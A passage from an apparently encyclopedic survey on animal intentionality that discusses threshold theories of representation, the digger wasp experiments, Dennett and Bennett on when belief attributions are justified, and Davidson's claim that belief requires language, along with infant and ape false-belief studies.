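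Nicholas Shea's condition is somewhat stricter. The behaviour that a representation helps to produce must be robust, which means, among other things, that different inputs can bring it about. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that closes them in response to either temperature or light just barely does. Robustness increases with the number of inputs, so it comes in degrees, but Shea also sets a minimum, which many plants and bacteria meet.

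These theories are stricter about history. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by pure accident. The copy would chat with Davidson's friends, and none of them would notice anything wrong. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so its parts have no functions in the historical sense, and on most function-based theories it has no beliefs. Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide to what intentionality is, as it once was to whether there could be water that was not H2O. Other philosophers avoid the result by defining functions without history, for example by what a part would contribute to survival now. Under the historical definition, ancestry or learning is itself a threshold, and inner complexity cannot substitute for it.

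### Higher thresholds

Fodor set a much higher threshold in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*. He proposed that a creature has mental representations if it can respond selectively to properties that no law of nature ties to its sensors. A paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, responds to light, but laws connect light with the chemistry that makes it move, and those laws alone explain its movements. People also respond to properties that appear in no such law. Someone may pick up a shirt because it is crumpled, but no law describes what crumpled shirts, as such, do to nerve cells. The shirt affects the eye only through properties like its outline and shading. The person has to infer from these that it is a crumpled shirt, and inference requires representations.

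One reply is that we could in principle explain the response without mentioning crumpled shirts, because everything about the shirt that reaches the eye falls under laws. Fodor could answer that we would then need a separate explanation for each pattern of light and would miss what the patterns have in common.

The frog raises a more awkward problem for Fodor, because it could be described as responding either to small, dark, moving things or to flies. On the first description, laws about light and nerve cells may cover its behaviour, and it belongs with the paramecium. But no law connects nerve cells with flies as such, so if the frog responds to flies, it belongs with us. To apply Fodor's test to the frog, we must first know whether an account of its behaviour should mention a representation of flies, which is what the test was meant to settle.

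Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), holds that perception begins with what psychologists call constancies. For example, a friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink, although the image on the retina does. Burge thinks we should attribute representations only where this adds something to a biological explanation. It adds nothing for the magnetic bacterium, because we can explain its behaviour fully by the magnets, the field and the benefit of avoiding oxygen. But a creature with size constancy has to separate the effects of an object's size from those of its distance, and its behaviour then follows the object's real size through many different patterns of stimulation.

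The fibres that Lettvin and colleagues studied don't by themselves distinguish a small, near object from a large, distant one. An insect one centimetre long at about 19 centimetres fills three degrees of the visual field, as does a bird 20 centimetres long at a little under four metres. But experiments that David Ingle began in the 1960s found that frogs choose prey by its real size over a range of short distances. The frog therefore passes Burge's test, while the bacterium fails it.

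In defense of function-based theories, Marc Artiga argues that Burge begs the question when he says that representations explain nothing in simple organisms. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, replies that these theories don't have to attribute representations so widely. They can require the system that produces a sensory representation to have constancies, which would exclude bacteria by Burge's own standard.

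Schulte has also used constancies to explain why a perception is about a snake rather than a snake-shaped image on the retina. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson objects that the core of this explanation is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's earlier solution.

A gradualist can add that constancy itself comes in degrees. Size constancy, for example, is imperfect when people on the pavement look tiny from the top of a tall building. Burge can reply that there is still a threshold, though a vague one, because a system with a little constancy has begun to separate the object from the viewing conditions and a system with none has not.

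In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin moves very reliably when the trigger is pulled, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason. But nobody would explain the shot by saying that the pin represented a pulled trigger, because the pin is only a link in a chain of causes. Ramsey thinks the inner states in Dretske's theory are also only causal links, and the frog's fly signal looks like one too. An inner map would be different, because an animal could use it as a stand-in for the place and work out a route on it.

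The best reply is that a state's causal role inside an organism doesn't explain everything we want to know. Much the same happens inside a bacterium whether it follows the Earth's field or a bar magnet's, yet it lives in the first case and dies in the second. Shea holds that we are justified in attributing content because it explains such successes and failures. Ramsey could answer that the field's direction and the oxygen's location already explain the difference, without our calling the bacterium's state correct or incorrect.

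Ramsey's answer is persuasive for a cell with one sensor and one response. It is weaker for an animal that can detect and act on the same thing in several ways, because the animal's successful actions may have nothing in common except that its inner state matched the outside condition. Bennett's unity condition is a similar requirement for belief.

### Sims's continuum

Sims argues in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that there is no sharp line where intentionality begins. He is responding to Fred Adams, who thinks that only states with conceptual content are cognitive. Adams holds that thoughts can be true or false and can separate two descriptions of the same event. For example, a room getting warmer is the same event as a rise in the average energy of the air's molecules, so someone who feels the warming is also sensing that rise. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without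 thinking anything about molecules. Adams holds that bacteria and plants have no such thoughts.

Sims puts what he calls weak intentionality at the bottom of his scale, and one of his examples is yeast. Some wild strains prefer glucose but can also live on another sugar, galactose. When glucose begins to run low, they start building the machinery to digest galactose before they need it, which takes considerable energy. Sims attributes two kinds of content to the cell's state. It describes a coming shortage, and it directs the cell to start preparing. The state can also be mistaken, for instance if glucose dips slightly in a place where there is usually plenty.

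States at this end of the scale always lead to action, so yeast can't anticipate a shortage and do nothing about it. At the other end, a person can believe for years that black widow spiders are dangerous before first acting on the belief during a visit to Los Angeles. Between these ends, states gradually come to concern longer stretches of time, depend less on what is affecting the senses now, and lead less directly to action.

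Sims's main argument against Adams is that cognitive scientists study much that involves no concepts. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball by running so as to keep it steady in the field of view, without calculating where it will land. This is a fair objection to a claim about what cognitive science studies, but it is weaker support for a continuum of aboutness. States could deal with gradually longer periods while conceptual content appeared only near the end. Sims also suggests that strong intentionality evolved out of weak intentionality and depends on it, but as with the heated water, a gradual history is compatible with a threshold.

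Sims's continuum also has a lower limit. An organism has even weak intentionality only if it spends resources now to stay stable later. Sims considers organisms that only correct disturbances as they happen to be mere reactors. A thermostat or a liver would presumably fall below this limit, and the magnetic bacterium may too, if its magnets only turn it. Sims leaves it to biologists to discover how many living things are above the limit. Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne call simple creatures' responses directed but deny that the responses have any content.

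### From representation to belief

Even if the frog's signal is a representation, it may be far from a belief. Papineau points out that a belief has no particular effect of its own. If two people believe there is ice cream in the fridge, the one who wants some will go to the fridge, but the one who is trying to give it up may stay out of the kitchen. The frog's signal has a single function, to help the frog catch what is in front of it. Millikan counts some simple states as both descriptions and directions, and the frog's signal is easy to read as both "food there" and "snap at it."

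Neander meant her theory to apply only to simple cases. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, describes its scope as low-level cognition without concepts. Millikan extends hers to belief. If an animal moves to the right for food, its belief is about whatever condition would normally make that movement succeed, which is food on the right. Tang shows that this account is hard to apply once confidence affects what the animal does. Suppose the animal is 70 per cent confident that the food is on the right, but goes left because any food there would be much better. Its action would succeed if there were food on the left, but the state we are trying to interpret is about food on the right.

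The problem doesn't arise for the frog because its signal is so closely tied to one kind of action. When an animal weighs one possibility against another, we can't determine the content of a single state from the success of a single action. Papineau's theory of belief includes desires for a related reason. On his theory, a belief is true if the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires it combines with. On a theory of this kind, the frog can have representations without having beliefs.

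Someone could therefore accept that frogs represent their prey and still hold that belief begins only when a creature can use the same state to serve different desires. Gradualists can point to animals in between, such as a bird that may eat a beetle or carry it to its chicks, depending on what it needs. If a single state guides both actions, that state is less tied to one action than the frog's signal is, though it has far fewer uses than a person's belief about what is in the fridge.

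## The digger wasp and the simple mechanism behind its behaviour

A frog's fly signal leads to a single quick response, but some insects carry out long series of actions that seem to need planning. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, finds a cricket and paralyses it with a sting that doesn't kill it. She drags the cricket to the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away for good. When the grubs hatch, they have fresh food. The wasp appears to know what her young will need.

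In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, described behaviour that undermines this impression. When the wasp gets home, she leaves the cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that she never pulled the cricket straight in.

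Most readers stop crediting the wasp with foresight once they learn of the forty visits. If she looked inside because she wanted a safe burrow and thought that something might be wrong, one look should have been enough to show her that it was safe. A much simpler explanation covers both her normal behaviour and the forty visits. Putting a cricket down at the entrance makes her go in, and finding it there when she comes out makes her pull it in.

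Repetition alone would not be a good reason to stop crediting the wasp with intentional states. A chess player in perpetual check may move the king back and forth between the same two squares because no other move is better. The wasp seems different because she has a better option and never takes it. Even so, the story is evidence only against her foresight. She might still have a simpler state that represents the cricket as out of place.

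### What the observers saw

Wooldridge did not say where he found the story. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to a popular biology book of 1931, and then to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Wooldridge left out an American wasp, described in the same paragraph of the 1931 book, that eventually dragged her prey straight into the burrow.

Fabre's results were mixed. All the wasps he tested in one colony kept repeating the routine, including one he tested forty times. In a second colony, some distance away, a wasp repeated it two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. Fabre, who rejected evolution and thought instinct was fixed, treated these wasps as exceptions. Later observers also found much variation.

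| Observer | Wasp | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham (1900) | One American *Sphex* | Broke the routine in each of three tests, after four to seven moves |
| Gerard Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before breaking the routine |
| Walter Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann (1985) | 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 broke the routine sooner |

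In the most systematic test, Brockmann moved the prey to fifteen different places in random order, between two and eight centimetres from the burrow. Of the remaining nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four failed to finish for other reasons. So even within one species, the wasps did not generally repeat the routine endlessly or break out of it quickly.

The visit may also be more useful than it looks. Teschner found that some wasps go inside to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Parasites are common near the burrows, and one might get in while the wasp is fetching her cricket. Brockmann thought the repetition helped to keep prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. If any of this is right, pulling the cricket straight in may not be the better move. Evolution could have favoured the routine for these reasons without the wasp understanding them.

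Breaking the routine doesn't require beliefs either. A reflex that weakened a little with each repetition would also fade in the end. The Peckhams' wasp took longest in the last of her three tests, which is not what we would expect if she had understood the situation. A wasp that Teschner watched on a steep slope is more impressive. The usual movements failed six times because her caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. The seventh time, she found a new way. She seized the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

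Keijzer concludes that the familiar story is misleadingly one-sided, though it is still in use. NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps, for example, presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour. A philosopher can still make the argument with an imaginary wasp that would repeat the routine for ever, since the question is what we should say about such a creature. But our reaction to the story may not be wholly trustworthy. Keijzer suggests that people find it compelling partly because the experimenter has complete control of the wasp. He cites a study in which moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. Control is a poor reason to deny that something has beliefs, because a chess player who gives perpetual check controls the opponent's king even though the opponent has beliefs.

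### From the wasp to every mechanism

If the wasp is not rational because a mechanism controls her, people may not be rational either. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that behaviour can't be both rational and determined by prior causes such as the state of a person's glands. Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) includes an essay of 1973 that uses the wasp to bring out what is right and wrong in this argument. Strander (1988), in *Tropism and Equivocation*, sets out the argument, as Dennett understands it, in four premises:

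1. Any system that has a mechanistic explanation is tropistic, meaning that stimuli control its behaviour in a fixed way.
2. If a system is tropistic, there are relevant considerations that do not affect it.
3. If there are relevant considerations that do not affect a system, it is not rational.
4. If a system is not rational, we cannot explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires.

It would follow that beliefs and desires can't explain the behaviour of anything that has a mechanistic explanation.

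Dennett accepts the first two premises and supports them by imagining that we try to improve the wasp. We could add a routine that makes her pull the cricket straight in if it has moved before. An experimenter could then think of another situation that defeats her, and we could add a routine for that one too, but there would always be another situation we hadn't provided for. After enough improvements, nobody would call her behaviour tropistic, but the same kind of system would still be controlling it. If human brains are finite mechanisms, they have the same limitation.

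On Strander's reading, Dennett rejects the third premise. A system can be more or less rational, depending on how many relevant considerations it responds to. The argument then shows only that people are imperfectly rational, which everyone already knew. Using "rational" to mean "perfectly rational" would save the third premise but make the fourth false, because we often explain the actions of imperfectly rational people by their beliefs.

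Strander doubts that this was MacIntyre's argument. MacIntyre called behaviour rational if "some logically relevant consideration" can influence it, which most naturally means at least one, not every one. In the passage Dennett quotes, MacIntyre reasons that if giving a man a new argument is both necessary and sufficient to change his mind, nothing else can be sufficient. Strander replies that MacIntyre confuses what makes behaviour count as rational with what causes it. We might count a roll of two dice as good only if it scores more than seven, but chance could still produce the score.

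MacIntyre's point about sufficient conditions has a more direct reply. If the man had to hear the argument to change his mind, then no cause that left it out could have been sufficient. But a full account of what happened in his brain would include the argument because, as Dennett points out, presenting an argument has physical effects like anything else. Its sound moved the man's eardrums and so affected his brain. MacIntyre has therefore ruled out only causes that bypass the man's reasoning.

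### Short and long explanations

Dennett thinks we stop crediting the wasp with beliefs because the explanation of her behaviour is so simple, not because it is mechanistic. If a movement can be explained as briefly as a knee jerk, we can't plausibly say that it resulted from beliefs. But suppose a physiologist hands us "twenty volumes of fine print" that describe how a man's brain controls his behaviour. We can't conclude from the wasp that this man has no beliefs, because the simplicity of her mechanism is what persuaded us that she had none.

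Dennett makes a similar complaint about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner had students watch while he trained a pigeon to turn clockwise in a circle. They said the pigeon was hoping for food, and he gave them a simpler explanation based on its training. Dennett replies that if Skinner had instead given them hundreds of pages about complex mechanisms inside the pigeon, they would have decided it was pretty smart.

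In Dennett's view, Skinner confuses explaining something with explaining it away. A lower-level explanation need not make a higher-level one false. Computers make out paychecks, for example, and a description of their switches explains how. If a computer couldn't really multiply because all it does is add very fast, then it couldn't really add either, because all it does is open and close switches. It is less clear that belief is like addition, since some people hold that a computer adds only because its users interpret its outputs as numbers.

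Anyone who thinks, as Norman Malcolm did, that a complete physical explanation leaves no room for beliefs will not care how long the explanation is. Even for those who agree with Dennett, length is only a rough guide to whether something has beliefs. The simplest rule that covers the wasp's behaviour is short, but a description of her every nerve cell would fill many volumes. An account of an avalanche that followed every rock would also fill many volumes, but talk of beliefs would not help us understand any of it.

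Dennett's principle is also hard to reconcile with his later view that a thermostat has beliefs of a very undemanding kind, since a thermostat's behaviour has a very simple explanation. He could say that a simple explanation rules out only elaborate beliefs. The wasp would then lack foresight but might still have some slight belief about where the cricket is.

### The unity condition

Bennett offers a reason why short explanations of behaviour count against attributing belief. He asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. He answers that explanations by belief can group together behaviour that chemistry would treat separately, and his unity condition requires them to do so. If we used them only because we often don't know the chemistry, they would be just a makeshift.

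He imagines an aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, and a single mechanism explains every case, so it would add nothing to say that the animal wants food and thinks waving its tentacles will bring some.

A second animal finds food by various smells and sounds, and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. Each episode may have its own complete chemical explanation. But the situations have in common only that the animal can do something in them to get food, or that they resemble situations in which it can. Bennett includes the resemblance to allow for mistakes. The movements have in common only that they would be likely to bring food in such situations. Because we can't describe what the episodes share without mentioning food, we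 are entitled to say that the animal wants food and thinks it knows how to get it. We can also predict that it will dig if the food is underground, even if we have never seen it dig.

This prediction would be no better than a guess if the animal had acquired its various ways of getting food by coincidence. Bennett therefore requires that they come from either evolution or learning. The animal may have inherited these mechanisms because they brought its ancestors food, or it may have learned for itself what works.

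The condition also helps us decide what an animal believes or wants. Suppose a monkey gives a warning call when a leopard is nearby. It might want the other monkeys to believe one is there, or it might only want them to climb a tree. If it calls only when they would respond by climbing, we have no reason to credit it with the more complicated desire. But if it also calls when they would use the information in other ways, only the more complicated desire covers all the cases.

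Wooldridge's wasp fails the unity condition at the burrow, because one short rule explains everything she does there. The wasp on the slope comes a little closer to meeting it, since she used different movements for the same purpose. The familiar story also leaves out Baerends's finding that his wasps looked after several nests at once, and that a wasp's inspection of a nest affected how much food she brought to it that day and even the next. He confirmed this by changing the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest. So she remembered what she had found, but this alone may not meet the condition, because a single rule, such as bringing more caterpillars to a nest that has few, might explain it.

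### Whether the scale can have a bottom

Bennett says that his condition makes the justification for belief talk a matter of degree, but that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale", including, he thinks, the thermostat. These claims are compatible because many scales have a zero. Someone with no money, for example, is not slightly rich. If talk of wanting food groups together *n* separate mechanisms, it replaces *n* descriptions with one, a saving of *n* − 1. An animal with ten ways of getting food would score nine. The thermostat, which McCarthy had compared to the number one, has only one mechanism, so it would score zero.

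Cases just above zero are harder. Suppose a builder adds shutters that close at dusk to keep the heat in. The house now has two separate mechanisms for keeping warm, so it scores one. Bennett can't exclude it for being an artefact, since he says his condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. He also accepts that a creator's design could, in principle, take the place of evolution or learning. He must either credit the house with a very slight belief or say how much more unity belief requires. If he sets a higher minimum, even a vague one, he holds a threshold view on which belief comes by degrees above the threshold. This view is consistent, but the unity condition doesn't specify the minimum.

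The immune system is a more serious problem. Fever, antibodies and the cells that swallow bacteria work in very different ways, and what unites them is that they tend to get rid of infections. They evolved, and parts of the system also learn from past infections. The system even makes something like mistakes, as when it attacks harmless pollen. It scores far higher than a thermostat, yet hardly anyone thinks it believes that there are bacteria in the lungs. Bennett could reply that belief requires unity and something more, but then a higher score doesn't always mean more belief, and we need to know what else is required.

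Suppose scientists found a brain state that occurred whenever an animal was seeking food and at no other time. This might also seem to threaten Bennett's condition, because the animal's behaviour would seem to have a single mechanistic explanation, leaving nothing for talk of beliefs to unify. But people who think that beliefs are stored representations would take the same discovery as evidence that the animal has beliefs. Bennett's best answer is that his condition concerns the situations an animal responds to and the movements it makes. These would still have nothing in common except their connection with food, and the brain state would help explain how the animal manages to respond to all those situations.

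## The dog at the foot of the tree and the claim that belief needs language

A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't notice. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Norman Malcolm, who published this story in the 1970s, thought anyone watching from a window would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

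By Bennett's standard, the dog is a much better candidate for belief than the wasp. Dogs follow cats by sight, sound and smell, go round fences and wait under trees, and it is hard to say what all this behaviour has in common without mentioning the cat. But in *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argues that the dog has no beliefs because it has no language. His view is that a creature has no thoughts at all unless it can express many of them and can interpret what others say and think. He doesn't claim that thinking is silent talking, or that we can think only what we can say.

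### What exactly the dog believes

The oak is the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. In a person these would be different beliefs, just as someone could believe something about Cicero without believing it about Tully, who is the same man. Davidson treats this sensitivity to description as a mark of belief. He finds it hard to make sense of such questions about a dog, and so hard to say which belief the dog has.

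Perhaps we can avoid choosing a description by saying that the dog thinks, of that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson answers that the dog must still pick out the tree in some way. The dog could hardly think of it as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. The dog needn't hold any particular one of these beliefs, but if it held too few, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, he adds that being able to tell cats from other things, which mice do very well, isn't enough for having the concept of a cat. To have the concept, a creature must understand that it could mistake something else for a cat.

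The question about the oak is less hopeless than Davidson suggests. If dogs can't tell old trees from young ones, a belief about the oldest tree would explain nothing that the dog does, and McCarthy's criterion of economy would exclude it. We could test whether the dog recognises the tree from last time by watching where it runs on later chases when it loses sight of the cat. Tests like these would rule out many English sentences as descriptions of the dog's belief, though they might never leave us with only one.

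We can also ask how large the network of beliefs has to be. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock accepts that thoughts depend on one another, but argues that animals can have simple thoughts of the kind a creature can show in its behaviour without words. The dog can't believe that trees need water, but it may expect cats to run away, to climb, and to be out of reach once they have climbed, and these expectations fit together. On this view, a dog can think that its owner is at the door but not that its owner will be back the day after tomorrow, because nothing it does could show the second thought. Couto (2022) notes that Glock thinks Davidson's own reflections lead to this intermediate position.

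The argument also has a logical gap. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that beliefs and sentences might both have definite content without belief depending on language. The dependence would follow only if nothing except language could have such content. Fodor, for example, thinks that animals may have an inner language of thought although they can't speak or understand a public one. Davidson himself says that the points about descriptions and networks suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language", which a gradualist could accept.

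### The heat-seeking missile

We explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and we have no other practical general method. Davidson agrees that this justifies the method, but he denies that it shows that dogs have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's movements than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and they would be justified but wrong. Davidson says that he knows better because people who wanted to destroy aeroplanes built the missile. Their beliefs and desires explain its movements, so we needn't credit the missile with the wide range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

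The missile example shows at most that attributing a belief can be useful even when the attribution is false. Davidson concedes that dogs differ from missiles in the two ways that matter most here, since their behaviour is far more varied and often nobody has a better explanation of it than one that appeals to beliefs.

Couto concludes that Davidson was only a sceptic, who held that we could never confirm that an animal thinks. This fits Davidson's remarks about evidence, but not his later essay, in which he says outright that dogs do not have beliefs.

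### The argument from surprise

Davidson's main argument looks for something that belief requires and that only language can supply. With the point about networks included, it has five steps:

1. A belief has its content only within a network of other beliefs, so a creature that has any beliefs has many.
2. A creature with many beliefs can be surprised to find that one of them is false.
3. To be surprised in this way, it must believe that its earlier belief was false, and so it must have the concept of belief.
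4. The concept of belief includes the idea of objective truth, which is the idea that things may not be as one believes them to be.
5. A creature can get this idea only by communicating in a language.

It follows that a creature without a language has no beliefs. It has no desires, hopes or intentions either, since Davidson holds that these depend on beliefs.

Davidson's example of surprise is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If the man merely stopped believing the coin was there, he would have changed his mind without being surprised. He is surprised because he is aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. A loud bang, by comparison, could startle a creature with no beliefs. Davidson claims that nobody could have many beliefs without sometimes being surprised as the man with the coin is, though he doesn't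 claim that we have a second thought about every thought.

Davidson discusses a case invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks this is strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thoughts about them. But he objects that Weiss's description begs the question, and he holds that a creature could learn a great deal without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true.

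People who talk to each other grasp this difference. To disagree about where the cat is, they must have the same claim in mind and see that at most one of them is right. The argument also requires that only language could provide the idea of truth, which Davidson admits he doesn't know how to show. He offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, because that takes a second bearing from another place. Similarly, he suggests, two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other can locate it in a shared world, provided that language connects them. He calls this triangulation.

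Roskies objects that acting together might serve as well as talking. She adds that a person can use another creature as a second point of view only if they already take it to be part of the outside world, so the idea of an outside world can't come from triangulation.

It is also doubtful that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. An animal can be ill without having the concept of illness, and a belief could be false even if the believer had never thought about falsehood. Davidson would say that belief is different because judging that something is so means taking a position one knows might be mistaken. This accurately describes a careful adult making up her mind, but Malcolm thought there was a simpler kind of thinking, in which a dog is aware of something without being aware that it is aware of it. Davidson gives little reason to deny this except his claim about surprise.

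### Four meanings of "concept of belief"

Roskies argues that Davidson's argument seems to work only because "concept of belief" changes its meaning. In its most demanding sense, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test. In the classic version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it while he is away. Children aged about four and over usually say Maxi will look in the cupboard, but most younger children say he will look where the chocolate is now. Roskies also considers weaker senses, and asks for each one whether belief requires the concept and whether the concept requires language.

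| What having the concept of belief involves | Does belief require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can have false beliefs | No, if three-year-olds lack it, since they plainly have beliefs | No, if infants already have it, as some experiments suggest |
| Attributing beliefs to others, without necessarily understanding false ones | Davidson gives no good reason to think so | Unclear |
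| Attributing simpler states to others, such as seeing | Possibly | No, because some primates seem to do it |
| Grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, because infants show surprise |

The argument works only if some row has "yes" in both columns, and none does. Davidson claims that believers must have the concept of belief and that having this concept takes language. Both claims look true if we read the concept weakly in the first and strongly in the second, but then the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

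The evidence that primates attribute seeing to others comes from experiments in which Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking animal tended to go for food that the dominant one could not see.

Davidson's best reply is that he meant an awareness that one was wrong, which lies between the weakest sense and the strongest. The dispute then depends on whether creatures without language ever have this awareness, and experiments are relevant to that question.

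### Surprised infants and watchful apes

Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind it while they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw only one toy than if they saw two. Many psychologists take longer looking as a sign that the infant expected something else.

Other laboratories got mixed results when they tried to repeat this. In 2017 Joan Christodoulou, Andrew Lac and David Moore combined 12 studies with 550 infants in all. On average, infants did look longer at the wrong number of toys, by about a third of a standard deviation. They thought journals had probably published too few of the failures, but that some effect would remain after allowing for this.

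Roskies thinks this is enough for surprise in Davidson's sense, because the infant compares what she expected with what she sees and gives up the expectation when they conflict. But a burglar alarm that compares a camera's picture with a stored one also detects a mismatch, and nobody thinks it has the idea of truth. The infant may be more like the man who merely stops believing in the coin. We can't tell from looking times whether she is aware of having been wrong, but they do show that an infant can have an expectation and lose it months before she can talk, which is awkward for anyone who thinks language must come first.

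A stricter test is whether a creature without language can recognize that someone else is mistaken. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a man watches a person in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes away, the costumed figure leaves, and the man comes back to attack it. As he approached, 30 of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. In a second film, the man looks for a stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the one he would choose. If the apes had been guessing, 20 or more out of 30 would not be very unusual, but 17 or more out of 22 would happen less than once in a hundred tries.

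The apes might have used a rule of thumb, such as that people go to where they last saw a thing. Kano and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned close up that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. Both groups then watched the same film, in which someone took away an object a man wanted while he was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque expected him to search where the object had been. They seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see, which a rule about visible behaviour doesn't easily explain.

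The ape films followed the design of an earlier study of two-year-old children, in which 17 of 20 looked first at the place where a mistaken person would search. In 2021, a team that included two of the original researchers could not reproduce the children's result in either of two laboratories. This makes first looks a less secure measure than they once seemed, though it doesn't show that the ape results are wrong.

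### Registration

Even if these results are sound, apes and infants might be keeping track of something simpler than belief, which Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill call registration. Roughly, an individual encounters an object when it is within her view or reach. She registers the object at a place if she encountered it there and hasn't since encountered it anywhere else. The registration is correct if the object is still there. If she tries to get the object, she will act as though it were where she registers it.

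This is enough to predict that the man will go to the wrong box. He last encountered the stone in that box, so he registers it there and will look for it there. An observer who understood this much could predict some of his mistakes without having the concept of belief.

Like a belief, a registration can be out of date, and it guides action together with a goal. But it relates an individual to an object and a place, not to a proposition, so it makes no difference how we describe the object or the place. If the dog registers the cat at the oak, and the oak is the oldest tree in sight, then the dog registers the cat at the oldest tree in sight. Davidson's question about which tree the dog has in mind therefore has a simple answer for registration, although it had none for belief.

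The same feature lets us tell the two apart. Suppose a man sees a toy that is red on one side and blue on the other, but thinks he has seen a red toy and a blue toy. We can't describe his mistake by saying where he registers the toy, because he may be right about where it is. Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults with a case like this. The participants' eye movements anticipated what a person would do if he was wrong about where something was, but not if he was wrong about what it was. Many of the adults and older children could still say what he would do. This suggests that people have a quick way of anticipating what others will do that uses something like registration, and a slower way that uses belief. Psychologists still disagree about whether infants have only the quick way.

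Apperly and Butterfill introduced registration to describe what an observer attributes to others, but we can also ask whether the dog itself registers things. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, describes registering as the most minimal sense in which organisms have belief-like states. This sense may be slightly too minimal for Malcolm's dog. The dog last saw the cat on the ground, running towards the oak, so by the strict definition it registers the cat on the ground, yet it barks up into the branches. Either it has a habit of looking up when something it is chasing disappears near a tree, or it has inferred where the cat is from where it was heading and what cats do. The second would be a small piece of reasoning and a step from registration towards belief.

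### The missing words

In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson argues that we lack words for the steps between no thought and thought because beliefs, desires and intentions depend on each other. Intentional action can't appear before belief and desire, because it is action explained by them, and beliefs can't appear one at a time. So we can't use the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" to describe the parts of a mind arriving one after another. We could describe each stage in the language of physics, but we couldn't match that description with one in terms of thoughts. If we trained a mouse to say "cheese", the word would mean nothing to the mouse. Infants utter their first words in much the same way, he says, and we have no good words for what is going on in their heads.

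It isn't obvious that this describes a threshold in nature. Davidson says that the universe is indifferent to our concepts, and that he is only describing a feature of some of them. He accepts that there are borderline cases, and he sets out a scale of languages. The simplest has only names and predicates, so it has a limited number of sentences. Adding words like "and" and "not" makes the number unlimited. Adding "some" and "all" lets speakers talk about objects in general, which he thinks makes a language rich enough for thought. But he adds that we needn't be dogmatic about where thought begins. *Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne 2017) opens with a quotation from a 1991 letter in which he wrote that whether animals have beliefs is not important in itself, since "one can use words as one pleases".

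If the threshold is more than a fact about the word "belief", the abilities that Davidson groups together must arrive at about the same time. The evidence suggests that they don't. Infants have expectations before they can speak, and three-year-olds say what they think before they can pass the standard false-belief test. A defender of Davidson can answer that the early abilities only resemble the mature ones, but would then have to explain the resemblance using vocabulary that Davidson says we lack.

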